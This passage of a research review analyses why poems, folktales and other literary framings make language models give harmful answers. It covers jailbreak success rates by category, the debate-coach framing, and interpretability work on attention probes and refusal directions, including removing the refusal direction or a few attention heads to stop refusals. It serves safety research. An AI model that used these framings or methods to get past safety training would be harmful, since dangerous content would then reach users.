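Bisconti and colleagues suggested two reasons why smaller models sometimes gave fewer harmful answers to poems than larger models from the same developer. Smaller models may fail to understand the metaphors and so miss the harmful request, or they may refuse by default when a prompt is ambiguous or unusual.

The first suggestion fits easily with the harm-salience explanation. In the two-threshold table, the heavy metaphor gets a recipe from the strong reader but only harmless advice about towers from the weak reader. The strong reader refuses the light metaphor, while the weak reader responds to it with a recipe. Greater ability can therefore make a model either more or less vulnerable, depending on how obscure the poem is. This could explain why GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight models show opposite patterns, but it also means the explanation can fit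 almost any pattern unless researchers measure comprehension separately.

xAI's Grok models are another exception to the pattern. Bisconti and colleagues report that these models follow it, but their table shows the reverse. Grok 4 answered 35% of the curated poems unsafely, and Grok 4 Fast, presumably the smaller model, answered 45%. On the converted poems they were almost level, at 34.4% and 35.6%.

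Failure to decode the poems is also unlikely to explain why the most resistant models gave so few unsafe answers. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, understood the converted poems well enough to answer nearly half of them unsafely. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered hardly any unsafely, and poor comprehension could explain that difference only if it understood poetry far less well than Qwen3-14B. Poor comprehension may still explain the resistance of very small models, as the Gemma 3 results suggest.

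The folktales help to separate the two suggestions, because each tale spelled out the harmful procedure and left little metaphor to decode. Small models should lose their advantage on the tales if they resist poems because they can't decode them, but keep it if they refuse unusual prompts by default. Bisconti and colleagues found that size made little difference. Within the GPT-5 family, unsafe answers no longer rose steadily with size, at 38% for nano, 35% for mini and 43% for the full model. This favours the suggestion that small models fail to decode poems, at least for GPT-5 nano, which had resisted every curated poem.

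Yet when models refused the tales, they seldom named the harmful content, and Bisconti and colleagues see this as a sign of default caution. Each suggestion could be right for different models. Icaro Lab could test this by labeling misunderstandings and refusals separately in the poem answers it already has, as Yona and colleagues did for the Gemma 3 models.

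## Explanation four: models have learned that art may break rules

The folktales spell out the harmful procedure, so a model that answers one has little to decode and may well recognise that the procedure is harmful. The licence explanation allows for this, because it holds that the model recognises the harm but has learned to accept it in art.

### Where a licence could come from

Pretraining text contains crime novels and ballads, along with reviews of them, school essays about them, and old arguments over whether to ban *Ulysses* or *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A model could learn from all this that readers judge a murderer's monologue in a novel differently from a confession. For this to explain weaker refusals, that background knowledge of what people find acceptable would have to remain after refusal training.

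In the folktale study, Bisconti and colleagues describe tales as "culturally sanctioned containers" for dangerous matter. If so, the plot can convey a threat or a transgression that the teller doesn't have to state directly. They see a similar pattern in models, which bring out a tale's harmful content as part of explaining it. But they cite no anthropologist for this view of tales, and the comparison is only an analogy. A village that tolerates a frightening tale has made a judgement about its listeners, and a model doesn't necessarily pick up the same tolerance by reading the tale.

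In the earlier poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues point out that poetic style is strongly associated with harmless contexts. This is almost the opposite of a licence to break rules, because a model that classifies poems as harmless would detect no rule-breaking to permit. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments fit this idea better than the licence explanation, because training on harmless requests for poems was enough to weaken refusals, without any dark literature. A useful follow-up would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on nature poems and another on murder ballads. If models learn a licence, the ballads should weaken refusals more.

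Models may also have learned from their developers that art can break rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". It added that no idea is off limits for discussion, but that a model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the content rules as allowing erotica and gore in appropriate contexts while still restricting hazardous information.

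The current version dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that five values now organise the guidance, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent" and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Under those first two values, a model given the baker's story should consider what the user wants the recipe for and what harm it could do, whatever the genre.

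In Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Askell and colleagues likewise want models to engage with fiction but warn of its misuse. The Claude models in the poetry study came out before the constitution, so it is only a rough guide to how Anthropic trained them.

The two companies that publish permissive rules like these had the least vulnerable models on the converted poems. If such rules caused the failures, we would expect their models to be among the most vulnerable. Perhaps a model that learns the permission from explicit guidance also learns its limits. Other developers' models may have learned a looser version from pretraining, or their weakness may have nothing to do with such a permission.

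### Depicting a crime and explaining how to commit one

All these rules distinguish in some way between depicting something and enabling it. A licence for art properly covers a story that shows the apprentice burning her first cake, the baker's impatience and the smell of the kitchen without giving quantities. The licence is misused when the baker recites weights, temperatures and times, and a reader could delete the characters and still bake the cake from what remains.

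Most literature depicts harmful acts without explaining how to carry them out. A detective novel names the poison and describes the body, but leaves out how to make the poison because the plot doesn't need it. A model that had only absorbed the habits of fiction would therefore answer a harmful request written as a poem with description rather than instructions. The judges in the poetry study would probably have rated many such answers safe, because they were looking mainly for steps, technical details and practical advice. So the licence explanation depends on a further assumption, that models extend permission to write about a subject into permission to explain it in full.

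Some genres might encourage that step. Bisconti and colleagues set their tales in a cyberpunk world partly because readers of the genre expect hidden archives, forbidden knowledge and long technical passages. If the genre's tolerance for technical detail matters, animal fables with the same content should get fewer unsafe answers. We can't tell whether they do, because the folktale study used only cyberpunk.

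OpenAI's 2025 rules suggest a sharper test. They relaxed restrictions on erotica and gore in suitable contexts but kept hazardous information restricted. A model that had learned this distinction correctly would become much more willing to write sexual content in verse, but no more willing to explain weapons. In the poetry study, however, unsafe answers rose more for weapons capable of mass harm (38.3 points) than for sexual content (24.6 points). These figures are averages over nine developers, most of which have their own rules, so they do not directly test OpenAI's. But verse did not make these models apply that distinction.

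### Prestigious genres and dull ones

This explanation requires the model to recognise the text as art. Poems are probably easy to recognise because they have line breaks and rhyme, and attention measurements in Qwen3-14B are directly relevant to whether the model recognises them. If models excuse art, they should excuse a genre more readily the more clearly it counts as art.

The five-genre benchmark doesn't show this. Galisai and colleagues got the most unsafe answers with theological debates and the fewest with stream-of-consciousness memoirs, which follow the style of James Joyce and Virginia Woolf and are surely the most literary of the five genres. Bureaucratic prose drew more unsafe answers than the memoirs but fewer than the debates.

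We could defend the explanation by saying that theology and administration have their own exemptions from the rules. Medieval theologians stated heresies at length to refute them, and civil servants write calmly about poisons and explosives to regulate them. A model might have learned that respectable institutions are allowed to handle dangerous material. I think this is a reasonable idea about human writing, but it extends the explanation to nearly every established genre, so the explanation is no longer about art.

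Every rewriting in that benchmark also came with an interpretive task, which makes the comparison less clear. Xiao and colleagues' style instructions had no such task. In their results, Shakespearean English weakened refusals more than a news story did, which fits the idea that models let art break rules, but a news story weakened them slightly more than a poem did.

### What the hazard categories can tell us

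If models have learned which subjects art may explore, poetry should increase unsafe answers most for common literary subjects such as sex, violence and despair, and least for subjects that poets ignore. The table shows results for eight of the 12 hazard categories reported in the poetry study. The last column comes from MLCommons, which tested the same categories with a set of established jailbreak techniques instead of poems.

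| Category | Prose (%) | Verse (%) | Rise in points | Verse ÷ prose | Rise with established jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.07 | 52.78 | 44.71 | 6.5 | 21.34 |
| Weapons of mass harm | 6.81 | 45.13 | 38.32 | 6.6 | 23.52 |
| Violent crimes | 9.01 | 46.61 | 37.60 | 5.2 | 19.33 |
| Intellectual property | 7.91 | 44.15 | 36.23 | 5.6 | 22.26 |
| Specialised advice | 5.13 | 40.43 | 35.30 | 7.9 | 20.32 |
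| Hate | 5.36 | 39.66 | 34.29 | 7.4 | 25.71 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8.34 | 36.83 | 28.49 | 4.4 | 15.25 |
| Sexual content | 11.90 | 36.54 | 24.64 | 3.1 | 6.41 |

At first sight, these results count against the licence explanation, which would predict the largest increases for subjects that art often treats. Poets have long written about love and death, yet the rates for sexual content and suicide rose least. The rates for privacy and intellectual property, which are rare subjects in poetry, rose more. The curated poems show the same pattern. The poem about psychological abuse, or gaslighting, had the lowest rate, at 24%, even though the word "gaslighting" comes from a play. Two poems about breaking into computer systems had the highest, at 84%.

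But differences between categories are weak evidence in either direction, because models refuse more firmly in some categories than in others. Suppose the cake developer also forbids pies, and its model refuses nine out of ten prose requests for each. Six of the cake refusals are close calls, but only two of the pie refusals are. If verse weakens every refusal by the same small amount, just enough to turn the close calls into answers, unsafe answers rise from one in ten to seven in ten for cakes, but only to three in ten for pies. Poetry would seem to give special permission for cakes, even though verse weakened both kinds of refusal equally.

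If a developer uses a separate filter to block sexual material in any style, verse can't raise the rate of answers much, however willing the model is. And where a model already answers many of the prose requests, fewer refusals remain for verse to remove. Which category shows the largest rise also depends on the measure. Privacy has the largest rise in percentage points, but specialised advice (medical, legal, financial and so on) has the largest rise as a multiple.

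Bisconti and colleagues attribute the pattern to filtering, writing that heavily filtered categories changed less in verse. This doesn't fit well with sexual content, which had the second-highest rate of unsafe answers in prose. They also write that the categories' relative sensitivity stayed stable between prose and verse, but sexual content went from the second-highest rate to the lowest.

The last column of the table is more helpful than either remark. Sexual content, suicide and child sexual exploitation moved least both in verse and under the established jailbreaks, in the same order. Their resistance therefore probably reflects how developers protect those subjects in general, and is weak evidence about poetry. A licence might explain why a category ranks unusually high in verse compared with other attacks. Violent crime rose from ninth place under the established jailbreaks to fourth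 in verse, which fits this explanation, but privacy rose from sixth to first, which doesn't. MLCommons used its own grading system, so even this comparison is rough.

The five-genre benchmark offers no clearer support. Rewritten prompts asking for advice about elections had the highest rate of unsafe answers, 68.99%, compared with 60.25% for those about violent crimes.

### The pull of the task

Competing objectives, in which a model's tendency to complete a task outweighs its tendency to refuse, can explain several of these results even if models have not learned that art may break rules. A structural analysis of the baker's tale covers each part of the plot, so it is incomplete without the baker's lesson.

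Developers put a lot of effort into training models to complete tasks. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists empowering developers and users alongside preventing serious harm among its aims, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Bisconti and colleagues cite earlier work in which structured analytical tasks shifted models from refusing towards finishing the task. But they describe their own results in terms of both permission and conflicting aims. In one passage they write that the analytical frame "licenses" the model to reconstruct the harmful content, and in another that the task overrides safety.

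Task pull easily explains why the dull genres work, because translating officialese is demanding even if no one considers it art. It also fits the models that resisted requests written as poems but complied with those written as tales. It explains the converted poems much less well, because they end in a plain instruction and contain no puzzle beyond understanding them.

Galisai and colleagues designed their prompts to combine an unfamiliar style with a competing task, so we can't tell from the prompts' success which one mattered. Two 2026 studies outside literature come closer to separating the effects of permission and task.

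### Asking for an explanation instead of instructions

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for less. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request more often after refusing the larger one (65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly), while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it less often (1.7%, compared with 24.7%).

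Those smaller requests asked only for an opinion about a class of institutions. When Jordan tried the technique on requests that models had refused in standard benchmarks, it produced no reliable gain for any model. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. To test whether the kind of output mattered, Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models refused on some attempts but not on others, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the 265 on all four attempts. Jordan calculates that the number would have been about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference.

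When requests are in plain prose, models seem to respond strongly to the difference between explaining a subject and equipping someone to act. A proper licence for art depends on the same distinction. A folktale prompt blurs it by asking for an analysis, which sounds like an explanation, although a full answer contains a procedure. A model that judged the request by what the output is called would answer it, and would also answer one framed as a theological debate or a bureaucratic translation. Such a model would be applying a licence for explanation, and art would be just one setting in which people ask for explanations. This account fits the poems less well, since they ask for the method outright.

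Jordan left the openly harmful prompts out of the experiment, so the 265 prompts were borderline cases in which an explanation may have been safe to give. There was also no control in which the requests were reworded but still asked for usable content, so some of the effect could come from rewording alone. And asking for a different kind of output doesn't always lower refusals. In the study of research misconduct, refusals rose when requests to do something were turned into questions about whether it was acceptable.

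### The debate coach

*DeflectBench*, which asked models for misleading arguments under different framings, provides evidence for both permission and pull. Two of its four models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, hardly refused anything, so only the other two are informative. The table shows how often those two refused.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 37.6 | 32.8 |
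| For a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| With a stated aim to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 |
| As a debate coach, for students | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Choose one of three fallacies | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The educational frame removed refusal almost completely without hiding anything. Across the four models, between 89% and 99% of the coaching answers named the fallacy they contained. This matches the licence explanation, in which a model identifies forbidden content and produces it because the setting makes it acceptable. The campaign results also support this explanation, since a stated purpose made both models tested there refuse far more often. Purpose seems to affect their responses, because a model that responded only to the task would treat a campaign and a classroom alike.

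The models may also have been right to allow these answers. A personal attack labelled as a fallacy for students to study is less deceptive than an unlabelled one, so writing it is closer to depicting a crime than to enabling it. The poems and tales, however, led models to reveal harmful details, which are dangerous even when labelled.

The last row of the table is harder to explain by permission. That prompt defined three fallacies and asked the model to pick one, without offering an educational purpose, yet refusals still nearly vanished. Claude mostly picked the personal attack, the type it refused most often when asked directly, and about three quarters of its answers included disclaimers that undercut the argument. Claude seems to have been torn between completing the task and its reluctance to do so, and to have completed it while expressing that reluctance in the disclaimers. Even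 a few of Claude's refusals as a debate coach concerned the task itself, objecting that the example claim wasn't a criticism, so the requested fallacy could not apply.

These framings change the role, the output format, the stated intent and whether a target is named all at once, so no row isolates one cause.

### Removing the permission or the task

To separate the licence explanation from competing objectives, an experimenter would have to vary the type of text and the task independently. The baker's lesson could appear word for word in a short story and in a page from a kitchen manual. Half the prompts would ask for a brief restatement of the lesson, and half for a long structural analysis that has to cover it. If models have learned a licence, they should give the recipe when the lesson is in the story and refuse when it is in the manual, whichever task they are given. If competing objectives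 explain the effect, models should give the recipe in the analysis and refuse the brief restatement, whichever text they are given.

A second version would keep the story and the analysis unchanged but remove the artistic licence by adding one sentence stating that the tale is a real recipe with the names changed. Refusals should return if models were relying on that licence, and should stay low if the models were focused on the task. Because the added sentence would also make the harm more obvious, the experiment needs a control sentence that points out the recipe but affirms that the story is fiction.

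The folktale study lacked a comparison with ordinary fictional prose, which would have supplied part of this design. The easiest next step would be for Bisconti and colleagues to resend their 40 tales with a simple question in place of the analysis.

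## Attention patterns when a model reads poems and prose

Sorokoletova and colleagues looked for signs inside Qwen3-14B that it distinguishes poems from prose, in the same paper where they analyzed poems device by device. They measured attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens.

When a model processes a token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more information. The weights add up to 1. For example, as the cake developer's model begins its reply to the metaphorical poem, it might give "tower" a weight of 0.5, "rises" 0.2, and the other words a combined 0.3. Each layer does this many times in parallel, using components called attention heads, each with its own weights. Qwen3-14B has 40 heads in each of its 40 layers, or 1,600 heads.

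### Condensing attention into 72 numbers

The team gave the model 2,397 harmful prompts, made up of the 1,200 converted poems and 1,197 of the prose originals. They recorded how much attention the first 50 tokens of each answer paid to the prompt. Longer prompts produce more numbers, so they reduced every recording to a list of the same length in four steps:

1. For each prompt token, they kept only the largest weight that any of a layer's 40 heads gave it.
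2. They averaged over three phases of the answer, each about 17 tokens long.
3. They averaged over four groups of layers with similar attention patterns. The first layer forms one group, the next four another, the next two a third, and the remaining 33 the last.
4. They averaged over six kinds of prompt token: figurative language, the harmful request itself, technical terms, scene-setting, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation.

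Each prompt has 72 numbers, one for each combination of three phases, four layer groups and six kinds of token. One of them is the average attention from the sixth and seventh layers to figurative words at the start of the answer.

These numbers describe the model's attention to the prompt while it answers. They leave out attention between the prompt's tokens as the model reads it, which is probably where the model would work out that the tower is a cake.

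### What the probes could predict

Sorokoletova and colleagues then trained one linear probe on the 72 numbers to tell poems from prose, and two more to predict whether an answer was safe, one for prose and one for poems.

| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | 50% | 98.5% |
| Safe or unsafe answer, prose | 50% | 67.3% |
| Safe or unsafe answer, poems | 53.1% | 65.8% |

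The model answered 637 of the 1,200 poems safely, so always guessing "safe" would be right 53.1% of the time. The poem probe improves on that by less than 13 points, removing only about a quarter of the errors. For prose, always guessing "safe" would have been right nearly 90% of the time, so the team trained and tested that probe on equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers. The prose probe's accuracy varied by about 9 points between tests, so the small difference in accuracy between the two probes is not meaningful. Two kinds of more flexible classifier did about as well as the linear probes.

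The 98.5% may reflect length rather than verse, because the poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. The team averaged over tokens to allow for this, but attention weights add up to 1, so a longer prompt still leaves less for each token. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the prompt and spreads it evenly. Each token of a 30-token cake request gets 0.02, while each token of a 99-token poem gets about 0.006. A probe could use this difference to separate the two without any information about verse. The largest coefficients are consistent with this explanation, since higher attention to punctuation and to function words both pointed to prose.

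The labels may also have helped the probe. Another language model marked which words were figurative, and a plain request for a recipe has few or none. If a text without figurative words gets an attention score of zero for them, the probe can recognise prose from the labels alone. A probe trained only on length and the number of words of each kind would show how much the attention measurements add, but the paper doesn't report one.

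Despite these problems, the result shows that Qwen3-14B detects some difference in form between poems and prose, because otherwise the two would look alike inside the model. It is weaker evidence that the model classifies the text as poetry.

### What this means for the four explanations

All four explanations allow for the model recognizing verse. The coverage explanation assumes that the model reads verse fluently, so a clear difference in how it processes poems and prose doesn't count against that explanation. If distance from ordinary prose weakens refusals, the model should refuse least often when it processes a poem least like prose. The team could check this with its existing data because the poem-or-prose probe scores every poem.

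Attention to the harmful request was the most informative kind of attention in both safety probes. The wording and harm-salience explanations both predict this, because both hold that refusal depends on how the model processes that part of the prompt. Among the poems, more attention to technical terms was associated with safe answers, as the wording explanation would predict, but so was more attention to figurative language. The second association counts against the idea that imagery distracts the model from the harm, and it would make sense if attending to "tower" helps the model identify the cake. In prose, both associations were reversed. These results are only suggestive, because the coefficients are small and the probes are wrong about a third of the time.

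The licence explanation requires the model to recognise art, so the result fits it. But a model can recognise verse without treating it as permission. The probe identified nearly all the poems, yet the model answered more than half of them safely. If Qwen3-14B has learned to treat verse as permission, it must do so for only some poems, and the probe doesn't show what distinguishes them.

### Are style and harm separate?

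Sorokoletova and colleagues go further and conclude that the model's processing of style is largely separate from its detection of harm. Their evidence is that the safety probes were weak and relied on largely different numbers from the probe that identified poems.

The safety probes compared poems with poems and prose with prose, so they could not detect an effect that verse has on all poems alike. Suppose verse draws the cake model's attention away from the request by the same amount in every poem, and this turns every borderline refusal into an answer. The shift would then cause all the extra failures. A probe could use it to identify poems almost perfectly, but not to predict which poems succeed, because they all share it. The team found a similar pattern. A better test would compare matched pairs where the poem succeeds and the prose fails with pairs where both fail, to see whether the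 model's attention changes more between prose and poem in the first group.

Reducing 1,600 heads to a few averages could also hide the ones that matter. Suppose a head that helps trigger refusals lowers its weight on "cake" from 0.4 to 0, while another head keeps its weight on the word at 0.5. The largest weight is still 0.5, so the first step would miss the change. Averaging over the last 33 layers would dilute any change that remained.

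Small groups of attention heads probably matter for refusal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* that refusals in several open models depended heavily on a small share of the heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Jailbreaks reduced these heads' contribution. Other heads can make refusal less likely. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), switching off about 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful outputs from reasoning models to below 10%. In Qwen3-14B, 3% would be 48 heads.

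*Representation in large language models* (2025) also points out that a weak probe is poor evidence that information is absent. Here the information was almost certainly present, because a reader can usually recognize a refusal by the fiftieth token. If the 72 numbers predict the outcome only two thirds of the time, they probably leave out much of the information available to the model.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much more attention 35 models gave to the style phrase in a request than to its harmful subject before answering. Models that gave relatively more attention to style tended to become less safe when the style phrase was present. The rank correlation was 0.456, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. This suggests that attention to style is connected to safety, but models from the same family tend to resemble one another. Mistral's models had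 the highest relative attention to style and Gemma's the lowest, so other differences between the families could account for some of the correlation.

### Does attention explain behaviour?

Even a strong link between attention and refusals would not show what causes the refusals. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design, on tasks such as judging film reviews. The attention weights agreed only loosely with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the prediction changed when a word was deleted. Jain and Wallace could also substitute very different weights with practically no change in the prediction. In one negative review, for example, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was".

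In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the loose agreement but objected to the substitutions. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights separately for each review doesn't show that a working network could have learned the replacements. They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and these alternatives were less extreme than the substitutions. On three of four datasets, the alternatives were also less useful than the original weights for guiding a simpler model. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, where 1 is perfect. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation of a prediction, though not the only possible one.

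*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed avoiding the argument over whether attention explains a model's output. Researchers who want to know which words affected an output could use saliency methods, which were designed to measure that.

More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the question on models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, they increased attention to function words and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Two models' predictions hardly changed, a third showed early signs of getting worse, and a fourth gave mixed results that roughly cancelled out. Function words and punctuation also did the most to separate poems from prose in Qwen3-14B. A token can receive a lot of attention and still pass on little information, as *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection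 in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. So the most visible difference between the forms may have little to do with why refusals fail.

This dispute matters less for the probes, which can predict an outcome from a pattern that doesn't cause it, than for the claim that verse works by changing how the model processes a request. To test that claim, researchers would have to change the attention patterns and see whether refusals return.

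### Beyond attention in one model

Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They suggest the mechanism is probably shared across models, because poems that work on one often work on others. But different models could fail on the same poem for different reasons, and some hardly fail at all. Reasoning could also matter, given the gap between the two versions of Kimi K2.

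They also did not examine the model's other main components. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The team suspects that much of the computation behind refusals happens in the unexamined components, and suggests looking for a direction that corresponds to poetic processing.

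*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for that suspicion. It studied jailbreaks that wrap a request in role play or a similar frame. The wrappers drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, and no other broad attention statistic reliably separated the two outcomes. The researchers also sampled 100 answers to one wrapped prompt from each of three models. Probes on the residual stream and the MLPs predicted compliance well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but much less well in Mistral-7B, where the outcomes were unbalanced. The probes read activations after the model had begun to answer, so they may partly have detected the opening words of a refusal.

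However, when Gautam and colleagues removed a few carefully chosen attention heads, the models complied with far fewer harmful requests and answered harmless ones about as often as before. These heads had not stood out in broad attention statistics, and the 72 numbers for Qwen3-14B could have missed similar ones.

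## The refusal direction when style changes

The refusal and harmfulness directions come closer to showing how a model interprets a request's words than attention weights do, which show only which words it uses. If a poem weakens a refusal, the activations it produces should lie lower along the refusal direction than those for the same request in prose. The model's estimate of harm might also fall, or it might stay the same.

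### Finding the direction by subtraction

The standard method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researcher runs a model on harmful and harmless requests, records its activations at one layer and one token position, and averages each group. Then:

- refusal direction: r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)
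- the same direction scaled to length 1: r̂ = r ÷ |r|
- projection of a prompt with activation h: h · r̂

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The result says how far the prompt lies along the direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose the cake developer's model had activations with only two. Its average activation is (5, 4) for cake requests and (2, 0) for bread requests, which are allowed. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A typical cake request then has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and a typical bread request has a projection of 1.2. If the model refuses requests with projections of 4 or above, it answers a cake poem with activation (5, 0.5), because the poem's projection is 3.4.

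We can also use the direction to change the model's response. To remove it from the cake request, we subtract 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.28, −0.96). The projection is now zero, and the model gives the recipe. Adding (3, 4) to the bread request moves it to (5, 4), and the model refuses it.

Arditi and colleagues removed and added the refusal direction in 13 open chat models. When they removed it at every layer and token position, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. It is weaker evidence of what the direction represents, because the harmful requests differed from the harmless ones both in their harmfulness and in whether the model was going to refuse them.

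### More than one kind of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a single refusal direction is a blend of several. It studied Gemma-2-9B, which refuses some requests for safety reasons and others because it lacks the ability. A language model rewrote 32 safety prompts as requests on the same topics that Gemma lacks the ability to fulfill. Steering Gemma with a direction rebuilt from the rewritten prompts increased the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 on 50 harmful prompts.

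*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of the same model into components and activated two of them separately on 50 harmless prompts. One caused only 8 refusals and the other 7, but random features caused none in 150 trials. The two components also produced different kinds of refusal. With one active, the model called learning a language potentially dangerous, while with the other it replied that a language model can't personally learn one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar split between refusing for safety and for lack of knowledge, though adding either direction generally made models refuse more. These results therefore refine the single-direction finding without overturning it.

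A result about tasks matters more for literary rewriting. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) placed the same text in 12 task frames, such as continuing the text, drafting a message or tagging parts of speech. Whether a model refused depended on the task, and the refusal direction also differed between tasks. So if a folktale with an analytical task scores low on a direction built from ordinary requests, the model's tendency to refuse may have weakened, or refusals of analytical tasks may lie along a different direction. The converted poems are easier to measure because they end in a plain instruction.

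### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal, which the subtraction mixes. In a chat prompt, the developer's template adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues left those tokens out, models refused harmful requests far less often, which suggests that refusals form at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

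The informative cases were harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for the answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The activations seemed to group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model would refuse at the second. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

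Resemblance alone can't prove this, since the model may have misclassified the requests it answered. Zhao and colleagues ran a better test. They followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects whether the model classifies a request as harmful, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether it refuses.

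Suppose the first number in the two-number example tracks harm. The cake poem at (5, 0.5) then has the same harm value as the prose request, and only its refusal projection is lower. A different poem at (2.5, 0.5) has a refusal projection of 1.9 and a harm value close to that of bread. The model gives the recipe for both poems, although it represents only the first as harmful.

The choice of prompts can make the harmfulness and refusal directions look more separate than they are. Kwon compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. He got about 0.1 in the deeper layers and at first concluded that they were separate. He later found that harmless prompts with alarming words had inflated the gap, because the model refused them without representing them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' test with an added question is less open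 to this objection because it measures how each direction affects the model's answers.

The refusal signal was low overall for jailbreak prompts, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high. In Qwen2, a classifier based on the model's own harmfulness signal caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Persuasion prompts use ordinary, fluent language, so they are closer to literature than strings of random symbols are.

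### What the explanations predict

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a poem that the model answers unsafely, compared with a prose version that it refuses.

| Explanation | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm salience | Low | Low |
| Coverage | High | Low |
| Licence | High | Low |
| Wording, if the harmfulness signal follows meaning | High | Low |
| Wording, if the harmfulness signal follows words | Low | Low |
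| Competing objectives | High | Possibly high, but outweighed |

If the harmfulness and refusal signals are both low, that is evidence against the coverage and licence explanations. If harmfulness stays high while refusal drops, the harm-salience explanation fails, but we still can't tell coverage from licence, because a model that never learned to refuse poems would produce the same two measurements as one that learned to permit them.

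The coverage explanation predicts a high harmfulness signal only if models learn what is harmful from something other than refusal training, which they probably do. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from the same bases. On the prompt set used for training, the probes' AUC (the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one) changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Most of the information was therefore present before developers turned these models into assistants. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected its harmfulness signal.

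Kwon's two-by-two test provides the best evidence on which row applies to the wording explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful prompts scored 0.98 on a harm probe with or without trigger words. Harmless prompts with trigger words scored only 0.23, although the model often refused them. In that model, the harmfulness signal followed the prompt's meaning, while refusal depended partly on its wording. But the harmful prompts were explicit even without trigger words, so the result may not apply to metaphorical poems.

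### A persona, a rewording and a piece of code

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of both signals under attack. The researchers built the two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the directions nearly coincide around layer 12, then diverge until they are nearly perpendicular in the late layers. The researchers measured successful examples of three well-known jailbreaks at layer 27 of 32.

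| Jailbreak | What it does | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona to play | High | Low |
| PAIR | Has another model reword the request repeatedly | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in computer code | Low | Low |

The results for DAN match what the coverage and licence explanations predict, and those for CodeAttack match what harm salience predicts. The results for PAIR match none of these predictions. Under PAIR, the model did not register the request as harmful, and it answered even though its refusal signal was active. Chua and colleagues write in their list of findings that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their measurements of PAIR show the opposite.

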